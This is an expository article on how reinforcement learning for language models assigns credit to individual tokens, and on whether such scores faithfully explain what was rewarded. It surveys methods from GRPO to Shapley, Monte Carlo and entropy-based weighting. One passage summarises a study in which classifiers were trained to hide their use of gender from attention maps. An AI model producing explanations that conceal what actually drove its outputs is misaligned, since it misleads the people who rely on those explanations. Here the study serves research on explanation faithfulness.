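# Testing whether per-token credit explains what reinforcement learning rewarded

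## Rewards, token credit and faithful explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. For a language model, the actions are the tokens (words and pieces of words) it produces, and the score usually comes once, for the whole response. Developers use this training to make models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write code and operate other software. Many methods now split the single score among the tokens, giving each one a number. These numbers seem to explain what earned the reward, and researchers can test whether they do. Most of the tests come from older research on saliency maps, which faced much the same problem in explaining image and text classifiers.

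### From reward to update

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. In each round of training, the policy generates a number of responses, called rollouts, by random sampling, and each rollout gets a score. A single score for a whole rollout is called an outcome reward. The policy update then makes a small change to the model's parameters that tends to raise the probability of the tokens in high-scoring rollouts and lower it for the tokens in low-scoring ones. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

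The score can come from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human or AI preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this network is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled by which one people preferred, and that training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The score can instead come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer or a final state against a fixed rule. Verifiers have become much more important, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of model training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

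A verifier can check only the final answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on mathematics with a verifier that checked the boxed answer, or the last number if there was no box, and returned 1 or 0. The working before that answer could affect the reward only by influencing what the model wrote next.

The rule behind the update is the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the prompt and everything written before that position, and $R$ for the reward of the rollout. Training tries to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. A verifier offers no gradient to follow, but the probability of a rollout does have one. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and this turns the gradient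 of $J$ into an average that sampling can estimate. The log-probability of a rollout is also, as far as the parameters matter, just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each token's gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely in its context. The number multiplying this term sets how far the parameters move, and the number's sign sets whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

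The raw reward can serve as that number, but it makes updates noisy, so trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because next-token probabilities sum to one and a term that weights all tokens equally cancels out. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout or token did than expected. Singh and colleagues use "credit" for the number that finally multiplies a token's gradient. People also use the word for a token's share of the reward, before further processing turns that share into a weight.

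### One group of four rollouts

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO needed a second network to predict the reward from each position, a network that is typically as large as the policy itself, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

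$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is 12 × 15?" and the policy produces these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Text | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We split 15 into 10 and 5. 120 + 60 = 180. | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | We split 15 into 10 and 5. 120 + 50 = 170. | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | We add 12 and 15. That gives 27. | 0 | −1 |
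| 4 | We take 6 × 30 instead. That gives 180. | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if the variance is computed by dividing by the group size, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets −1. If only the first rollout had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

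Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for the case where no reward arrives before the end. The reward still to come is then the same from every position in the rollout, and the baseline is one number for the whole group, so the advantage doesn't depend on position. Rollout 2 is sound up to the plus sign, but the tokens before that point still get −1. In rollout 1, the final full stop gets as much credit as the "60".

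The group as a whole can still single out the decisive token, even though no individual credit score does. The word "We" opens all four rollouts in the same context, so its gradient is the same vector each time, and the four contributions (+1, −1, −1, +1) add up to zero. The text that rollouts 1 and 2 share cancels in the same way, which leaves that pair with a push towards "60" and away from "50", plus pushes on everything after. The "We" terms cancel exactly if the update simply adds up tokens, but only approximately in versions that first divide each rollout's sum by its length. With exact cancellation, "We" in rollout 1 has a credit of +1 even though the "We" terms, summed over the group, have no net effect on the update.

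Real responses rarely share their wording for long, so after the first few tokens the pushes on filler cancel only on average, over many samples. In any single update they remain as noise.

### The case for finer credit

The noise matters more as rollouts grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. A model that works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, can use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in one rollout. With one reward at the end, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Most systems for training search agents still work this way, according to *KnowGPO* (2026).

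*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives a smaller, more concrete example, in which a model writes a database query that selects one wrong column. Training uses several rewards, and credit from the other rewards can outweigh the penalty for the failed result, so the whole query, including the wrong column, gets positive credit.

Giving credit to the tokens that made the difference is meant to let the policy learn the same thing from fewer samples. The overview in *ASTERISM* (2026) includes proposals based on learned value functions, sampled continuations and the attention weights of a reward model. Results so far are mixed. Zhang cites one method, SPRO, with a reported 3.4-fold gain in training efficiency over GRPO. Singh and colleagues scored steps by sampling continuations from them. On a small Qwen model, their method was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO after equal numbers of updates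 but 14.3 points behind after equal numbers of generated tokens, because the continuations made up 91% of the tokens it generated.

### Credit as an explanation

Engineers compute per-token credit to improve training. But people are used to seeing explanations given as a number per token, and the papers encourage them to read credit as an explanation too. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes a method that puts the heaviest penalty on the "culprit" tokens behind an erroneous step. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes attributing the outcome to "the true driver tokens". Credit read this way is an attribution, meaning a number per token offered as an explanation.

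A figure in *Video-FLAIR* (2026) colours spans of a response yellow where training amplifies the gradient and purple where it suppresses it. The yellow spans are mostly those inside certain tags, or those the verifier matched to the video, because the designers chose to give such spans more weight. The colours show that choice accurately, but they don't show whether the yellow words earned the reward. *CAST* (2026), a method for training one model to imitate another, breaks down the credit in a chunk of six tokens, where equal shares would be 16.7% each. The method gives 45.8%, 28.6% and 25.6% to three tokens about which the model was uncertain, and practically nothing to the digits and operator in $2^6$, which the model was almost sure to write. A reader who took those shares as a measure of importance would conclude that the mathematics hardly mattered.

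Saliency research has already faced a similar problem. A saliency method takes a trained model and one input and gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which the number is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and the result is a map that highlights the influential pixels. For text, many researchers instead used attention weights, the numbers with which a network mixes information from different words. For years people judged such maps largely by eye. The inventors of SmoothGrad, a popular method, said that without a ground truth they could only assess the maps qualitatively. Later experiments found that several methods produced sensible-looking maps for networks that had learned nothing.

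*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

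Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built a token map of this kind on purpose. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They had made female surgeons and male physicians scarce in the data, so gender was a useful clue. Accuracy was 96.4%, and 93.8% when they masked the gender pronouns. They then added a penalty, $-\lambda \log(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the share of attention on words such as "she" or "Mr." and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In one type of network, $m$ dropped from 50.3% to 0.08% while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The classifier still used gender, but the map no longer showed it. People thought gender had influenced the prediction in 66% of cases when they saw the original maps, and in none when they saw the manipulated ones.

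Human judgement measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg want it kept out of tests of faithfulness. They are equally wary of treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, because the more plausible highlights would accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Similarly, per-token credit that improves training may not explain what was rewarded.

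Credit is part of the update, unlike a gradient map drawn after the fact, but that doesn't guarantee that it explains the update faithfully. Attention weights are also part of a network's computation, yet in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment the weights on the gendered words were tiny while the information reached the output through the representations of neighbouring words. Credit can mislead in a similar way because it multiplies a gradient. For a token that the policy was already almost certain to produce, that gradient is close to zero, so even a large credit has little effect. In the group of four, the terms for "We" cancelled regardless of the individual scores. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other, and the same caution seems right for training signals.

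### What would count as evidence

Suppose we have the following from one training step: a batch of rollouts, a credit score $c_{g,t}$ for each token $t$ of each rollout $g$, and the parameters before and after the step, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. What evidence would show that the scores explain the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$?

The basic update is $\sum_{g,t} c_{g,t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{g,t} \mid s_{g,t})$, where the per-token scores $c_{g,t}$ are the weights. Their role in this formula doesn't show that they explain what was rewarded, because the same values assigned to random positions would have had the same role. The open question is whether the scores also identify something that existed before they were assigned or that follows from the update, such as the tokens that caused the reward or those that changed the policy's later behaviour.

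Anyone who runs a test has to say which of these they mean. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, semantic plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified scalar. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the choice matters even in the simpler case of a fixed model, because any two of three established criteria rank some explanations in opposite order. Their framework leaves out tests that retrain the model. Policy updates add this complication because the thing to be explained is a change in the model.

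Once the claim is fixed, it has to be tested with an intervention whose result could contradict the scores. Changing high-credit tokens should affect whatever the scores are supposed to explain, whether that is the reward, the update or later behaviour, more than changing low-credit tokens does. The real scores should also predict these effects better than the same scores randomly shuffled across tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass every such test everywhere, and call for judging degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Credit scores should probably be judged for a particular method, policy and task, and perhaps only for a stretch of training, because each update changes the policy that produced them.

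## How credit is computed for each token

Some methods compute per-token credit by splitting a reward model's score across the tokens. Others have the policy continue a rollout or score it a second time. A few use only the policy's uncertainty, without the reward.

The resulting numbers also enter training at different points, depending on whether they are loss weights or token rewards. A loss weight multiplies a token's gradient directly. With token rewards, the trainer first computes an advantage by adding up the rewards from that token onwards and subtracting a baseline, then uses the result to weight the token's gradient. A large reward on one token therefore also raises the weight on the tokens before it, so a map of the rewards looks different from a map of the weights.

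### Splitting a reward model's score

Take a reward model for favourable film reviews that gives the response "not moving" a score of −2. Suppose it gives 3 when "not" is blank, −1 when "moving" is blank or still unwritten, and 0 to an empty response. Four published ways of computing credit would then divide the blame like this (the scores and attention weights are invented):

| Method | "not" | "moving" | Sum |
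|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Shapley value | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Replacing one word by a blank | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Difference between successive prefixes | −1 | −1 | −2 |

They don't even agree on whether "moving" helped. All four answer a reasonable question about the same reward model, but the questions differ.

The attention method is the oldest of the four. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, named it Attention Based Credit, or ABC. A reward model usually computes its score from the last position in the text. ABC takes that position's attention weights in the final layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to sum to one over the response. With $\alpha_t$ for the resulting weight on token $t$ and $r$ for the score of the whole response,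 the token reward is

$$r_t = \alpha_t \, r.$$

The trainer adds this credit to the usual reward at the end of the response, or mixes the two. The reward model has already computed the attention weights, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

Chan and colleagues wrote that attention maps "can be seen as feature attribution". On that reading, a token's ABC score is the share of the reward that the token supplied. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total, and a word that made a good response worse still gets positive credit. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, add that much of a reward model's computation happens in earlier layers, which ABC ignores. In their example, ABC gives a large share to the final full stop and almost nothing to important words earlier in the sentence. Given what Pruthi and colleagues did with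 attention on gendered words, even a sensible-looking ABC map would be weak evidence.

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, replaces attention with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The players here are $N$ pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any set $S$ of pieces, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only those pieces are present, with blanks in place of the rest. The credit of piece $i$ is

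$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of all pieces. The bracket is the change in score when piece $i$ joins the pieces in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly those pieces come before $i$. The Shapley value is thus a piece's average contribution over every order in which the response could have been assembled.

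"Not moving" has two such orders. If "not" is added first, the score falls from 0 to −1, and adding "moving" lowers it to −2, so each token contributes −1. If "moving" is added first, it contributes +3 and "not" then contributes −5. The average contribution is −3 for "not" and +1 for "moving".

In any one order, the contributions add up to the full score minus the score of the empty set, because each step starts from the score where the last one ended. Averaging over orders leaves this total unchanged. Cao and colleagues set $v(\emptyset) = 0$, so the shares sum to the reward, which is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: pieces that contribute equally get equal shares, a piece that never changes the score gets zero, and when two scoring functions are added, each piece's shares add too.

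They illustrate this with a model that continues the prompt "While some scenes were" and is rewarded for positive sentiment. It writes that the scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gives +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful", −0.5 to "disturbing" and −1.8 to "sit". Most people would probably have blamed "disturbing" more than "sit", but that doesn't make the scores wrong, because they describe the reward model rather than a human reader.

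The scores depend on how the reward model reacts to text with missing pieces. Cao and colleagues say that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected reward after the policy fills the gaps, and that leaving them blank is a practical substitute. They also warn that the method may not suit verifiers that check only a final answer. If a verifier checks only for "180", any set of pieces containing "180" scores 1 and any other set scores 0. The Shapley value then gives the whole reward to "180" and none to the working.

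Exact Shapley values also need $2^N$ scores for $N$ pieces of text, which is more than a million for 20 tokens. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, which are computed by sorting the pieces into nested groups. When SCAR computes the credit for one piece, it adds or removes each of the other groups only as a whole. The number of reward-model calls then grows with the square of $N$. Using phrases or sentences as the pieces reduces the number further but makes the credit coarser.

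In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn the output of two standard explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, into token rewards. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of many copies of the text with different tokens masked. A softmax converts the resulting token scores into positive shares that sum to one, and each share is multiplied by the reward. This can reverse the explanation. In "not moving", scores of −3 and +1 would become shares of about 0.02 and 0.98, so the helpful word would take 98% of the penalty. The method then mixes these token rewards with the ordinary whole-response reward. An automated search over 25 short training trials picks the mixing weights that give the highest reward on held-out prompts, so the final token rewards also reflect what trained well.

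Process-to-Token, or P2T, from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, replaces one token at a time. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the whole response. With $E$ for the embeddings of the text (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the reward model), $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ for that of a null token, the influence of token $i$ is

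$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

The exact difference on the left would need a separate run of the reward model for every token. The approximation on the right needs only one forward and one backward pass for all tokens together. It takes the slope of the reward at the actual token and treats that slope as constant all the way to the null token. Replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate can be quite inaccurate if the slope changes between the two tokens.

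Even exact influences may not add up to the reward. In "not moving", each word's influence is measured by removing that word and keeping the other, so both influences include the effect of combining the words, and they sum to −6.

The influence has a clear meaning as an explanation: the step would have scored this much less without the token. P2T discards part of that meaning before training. Its reward for token $i$ in a step with score $R_s$ is

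$$R_i = R_s + \eta \, w_i \, R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. The absolute value removes the sign. In a step with a positive score, a token that dragged the score down sharply therefore gets one of the largest rewards. In a bad step, the heaviest penalty can fall on the token that did most to hold the score up. The paper tried a version that kept the sign, but accuracy after training was 52.6% against 53.8%, so the unsigned version became the default.

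Scores of this type also depend on which null token replaces the missing word. Accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token and 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn. The paper suggests that the end marker itself carries information, since a process reward model's score depends partly on whether the response is complete.

The last row of the table belongs to Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*. Their credit is the change in the reward model's score as each token arrives. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$,

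$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

The reward model already computes an internal state for every position, so applying its scoring layer at each one takes little extra computation and no retraining. The differences between consecutive scores add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. Where Shapley values average a token's contribution over different orders of adding tokens, RED in effect uses only the order in which they were written, and it leaves later tokens out instead of blanking them.

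In the paper's illustration, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest reward. This accurately shows when the reward model's score went up. It is less certain that the intermediate scores mean much, because developers train reward models to compare finished responses. A low score halfway through "not only moving but funny" might just reflect an unfinished sentence.

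### Letting the policy continue

A verifier can't grade half a solution, but it can grade what the policy makes of one. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, stop at an intermediate point $s_t$, let the policy write $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and average their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

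The average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value, meaning the expected reward from that point on. The difference is the credit. (At the end of a response, the actual reward takes the place of the next value.)

In the 12 × 15 example, suppose the policy has written "We split 15 into 10 and 5. 120 +". If 5 of 9 continuations from there end in 180, the value is about 0.56. If all 9 continuations after "60" succeed and none after "50" do, then "60" gets +0.44 and "50" gets −0.56. Each earlier token gets credit only for how much it changed the chance of success. These scores are much closer to what people mean by "the step that decided it" than GRPO's, which are the same for every token.

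A token's credit measures how much choosing it changed the current policy's chance of success. A stronger policy might recover from "50", in which case the same token would earn a smaller penalty.

Kazemnejad and colleagues use $K = 9$ and compute one credit per reasoning step, which all of the step's tokens share. Nine samples make a rough estimate. At a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the value is about 0.17, and that of the difference between two independent estimates is about 0.24. A credit of +0.2 could easily be noise. The estimates are unbiased, so the errors tend to cancel over many updates, but someone inspecting a single rollout sees just one draw. (Restarting from copied text can add noise of its own.)

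Many steps are easier to estimate because the policy is almost sure to succeed or fail whatever it writes next. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. They took the average of 256 continuations as the true value and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. The value network in ordinary PPO, which also produces a credit for each token, started with low accuracy and reached 65%. Its accuracy at identifying the best of five possible next steps was close to chance for most of training. PPO's credit would therefore be a poor guide to which steps mattered, at least in these mathematics experiments.

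Computing the better estimates made each training iteration take up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

### Scoring the rollout again with hindsight

Hindsight credit avoids new continuations. It compares how likely an action was when the policy took it with how likely the action looks once the outcome is known. With $o$ for the outcome and $h$ for the probability in hindsight, Bayes' rule gives

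$$\frac{h(a \mid s, o)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(o \mid s, a)}{P(o \mid s)}.$$

A ratio of 2 on the left means the action doubled the chance of the outcome. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses this identity to connect hindsight probabilities to an action's effect on future outcomes. In the multiplication example, "60" raised the chance of success from 5/9 to 1, so its ratio is 1.8. VinePPO's +0.44 is the difference between the same two probabilities.

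The difficulty is getting $h$, for which the classical method trains a separate model. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead puts the outcome into the language model's prompt and has the model score the recorded action again. This method, HCAPO, assigns credit to whole actions, such as a tool call or a move in a game, so every token in an action gets the same credit.

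HCAPO doesn't compute the full ratio in practice. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that it divides each hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the rollout instead of by the action's original probability. An action that was already likely can therefore get a high score even if knowing the outcome doesn't change its probability.

RELACE scores every action twice, with and without the final observation in the prompt. It averages log-probabilities over the action's tokens so that length doesn't dominate, and takes the ratio $u_t$ of the two scores. It divides $u_t$ by its average over the rollout, clips extreme values and multiplies the discounted reward by the result. It then compares the product across rollouts that passed through the same observable state, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

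Two of these design choices limit what the final credit can show. First, when the reward is 0, the product is 0 for every action, whatever the ratios were. Second, in successful rollouts, RELACE sets all negative results of the comparison to zero to protect useful behaviour, so a wasteful detour never scores below the rollout's overall advantage.

The papers also disagree about what hindsight scores mean. The HCAPO paper describes identifying "critical actions that causally lead to the observed outcome", while Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights represent relevance, not causal contribution. The second description seems right. Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the chance of success only if $h$ is the true conditional probability, and a prompted model only estimates that probability. A model that has just read the answer may favour actions that resemble it, whether or not they helped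 to reach it.

### Finding the tokens for each reward

With several rewards at once, a single relevance score per token can't show which reward the token affected. The method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, called MRTPO, computes a separate score for each. It collects the information that each verifier uses, such as the required format, a database error message or a reference query. The policy then scores its own response under two prompts. One contains the information for all the rewards, and the other leaves out the information for reward $k$. With $p_t^{\text{all}}$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ for the two next-token distributions at position $t$, the relevance is

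$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_t^{\setminus k}\big)/\ln 2}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The relevance is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. The full prompt with one item removed is a better control than the bare prompt, since any extra text can shift predictions a little.

MRTPO spreads each reward's advantage over the tokens with weights

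$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, q_{k,t}/\bar q_k,$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance in the response and $\beta$ sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. It then adds up the rewards at each token. In one example, the model queried a table called "telefone" although the database had only "phone". Removing the error message changed the prediction mostly at "telefone", so the penalty for a query that wouldn't run landed mainly there, while the credit for correct format went to the formatting tags.

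A high score is meant to show that what the verifier checks affects what the policy would write at that token. But the distance has no direction, so it can be equally large whether the information makes the policy abandon the token it wrote or become surer of it. Only the reward's advantage determines whether the token is reinforced or discouraged. The second scoring pass, which the paper calls "self-replay", generates no new text, so it doesn't test whether a different token would have changed the reward.

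### Comparing two models

Another kind of credit keeps the context fixed and compares two models. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy has the form

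$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected future reward, less future penalties, after writing token $a$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s).$$

The last term is the same for every possible next token, so the log-ratio ranks the alternatives at a position by their value. Zhang credits this result to Rafailov and colleagues (2024) and concludes that any model trained on preferences already contains token-level credit. If training doubled a token's probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the token's implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.07.

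*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* compares P2T with two methods that use such ratios as rewards. PRIME uses the ratio between a reward model and a reference model, and keeps training the reward model on outcomes as the policy learns. SPRO uses the ratio between the policy and the reference model.

The algebra holds for the best possible policy, which a real policy has not yet reached. SPRO's ratio reliably shows only how far training has already moved a token's probability. This is useful, but the P2T paper reasonably objects that it doesn't directly assess whether a reasoning step is correct. If an earlier flaw in the reward taught the policy to use a pointless phrase, that phrase would have a high ratio and would keep earning reward.

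### Using uncertainty instead of the reward

The cheapest methods infer importance from the policy's own probabilities. If the policy was almost certain of a token, the reasoning goes, the token can't have been a real decision. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, rank the tokens of each response by entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. With $q$ for a token's position in that ranking, from near 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least, they multiply the response's advantage by

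$$w(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda}, \varepsilon\big).$$

In correct responses, $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the floor $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The weight is close to 1 for the most uncertain token, 0.5 a tenth of the way down the ranking and 0.1 from about a third of the way down. Wrong responses have $\lambda = 0.14$ and no floor. The reward decides the sign of the credit and which $\lambda$ applies, but it has no part in ranking the tokens. (Two further corrections deal with easy prompts and very uncertain batches.)

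Zhao and colleagues define the forking value $\nu$ of a position as the variance of the chance of success across the policy's possible next tokens. They show that it is the product of a fork probability and a consequence, $\nu = C\kappa$. The fork probability $C = 1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in the chance of success between two draws that differ. $C$ can be computed from the policy's probabilities alone, but estimating $\kappa$ requires sampling continuations.

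Suppose the policy gives the token "60" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, and that "60" always leads to the right answer while "50" never does. Then $C$ is 0.48, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the forking value is 0.24. If the same split is instead between "so" and "thus", and the choice has no effect on the answer, $C$ is still 0.48 but the forking value is zero. The entropy is the same in both cases, so a method based on entropy can't distinguish them.

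The proxy does better on average. Zhao and colleagues sampled continuations from many positions and found that the tenth with the highest entropy accounted for half the forking value in correct responses. Consequence was roughly constant across the entropy ranking, except in the top 0.25% (about two tokens per response), where it was about six times higher. A very low score is also reliable, because the forking value can't exceed $C/2$. If the policy had almost no alternative, the choice of token can't have changed its chance of success by much on average, whereas a high score shows only that the policy had alternatives.

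*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, $M = p_1 - p_2$. Entropy can be high even when one token is clearly the most likely, if there is a long tail of unlikely alternatives, whereas the margin shows whether the second token was close to the first. The uncertainty score $h$ is 0 for a margin of 0.9 or more and 1 for a margin of 0.3 or less, and it changes linearly in between. The token's raw weight is $4^h$ if the response has a positive advantage and $4^{-h}$ if it has a negative one. The method then divides each raw weight by the average weight, so that the mean credit in the response stays the same.

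For three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. In a good response, the tokens get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the advantage. In a bad response, the multipliers are reversed, so the token the policy was surest of gets 1.71 times the penalty. CreditFilter instead puts most of the penalty for bad responses on the uncertain tokens.

Both papers report higher accuracy than the baselines trained in their experiments. But if we used their scores to explain the same wrong answer, we would blame opposite tokens depending on which paper's scores we used. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their scores explain wrong answers, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming the margin finds the decisive points in reasoning better than entropy does.

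The table below lists the practical differences. "Both" means that the method uses the reward (or the information behind it) and the policy's own probabilities or continuations.

| Family | What it uses | What it returns | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (ABC) | Reward model | Token reward | Almost none |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | Reward model | Token or phrase reward | Reward-model calls that grow with the square of the number of pieces |
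| SHAP and LIME with a softmax (Koo and colleagues) | Reward model | Token reward | Many masked copies of each response, plus 25 short training trials |
| Null-token gradient (P2T) | Process reward model | Token reward, added directly to the loss weight | One forward and one backward pass |
| Prefix differences (RED) | Reward model | Token reward | Almost none |
| Log-ratio (DPO, PRIME, SPRO) | Policy and reference model; in PRIME, a reward model and a reference model | Token reward (implicit in DPO) | Scoring by two models; PRIME also trains its reward model |
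| Monte Carlo values (VinePPO) | Both | Loss weight | Nine continuations per reasoning step by default |
| Hindsight ratio (RELACE) | Both | Loss weight | Scoring each action with and without the outcome |
| Relevance per reward (MRTPO) | Both | Loss weight | One scoring pass per reward, plus one shared pass |
| Entropy or margin (CreditFilter, Liu and colleagues) | Policy; the reward sets the sign and, in CreditFilter, the width | Loss weight | No extra model passes |

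## What a credit score could be an explanation of

Two credit methods can blame opposite tokens for the same wrong answer without contradicting each other, because their scores may explain different things. A per-token score could explain at least four:

| Target | Definition | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward dependence | How the reward changes when tokens in a finished response change | Edit the response and score it again |
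| Value change | How much writing a token changed the policy's chance of success | Let the policy continue from just before and just after the token |
| Parameter push | How far, and in which direction, the token's gradient term moved the parameters | Compute that term |
| Behaviour change | Which outputs became more or less likely after the update | Compare the policy before and after |

In training, the reward depends on the finished response, the policy's choices while generating it change the chance of a good reward, the update changes the parameters, and the new parameters produce the later behaviour. A credit score that is right about one of these steps may not be even roughly right about the next.

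The multiplication example shows why it needn't be. Rollout 1 ended with "120 + 60 = 180". Suppose the verifier checks only the final number. If we change "60" to "50" and leave the rest alone, the reward is still 1, because it depends only on "180". But "60" has a value change of +0.44, because it raised the policy's chance of success from 5/9 to 1, while "180" has a value change of zero, because by then the policy was sure to write it. GRPO gives both tokens a credit of +1. We can't tell from any of these numbers what the policy will do next time. It might now be more likely to write "60" after "120 +" in other problems too, such as 12 × 14, where the right number is 48.

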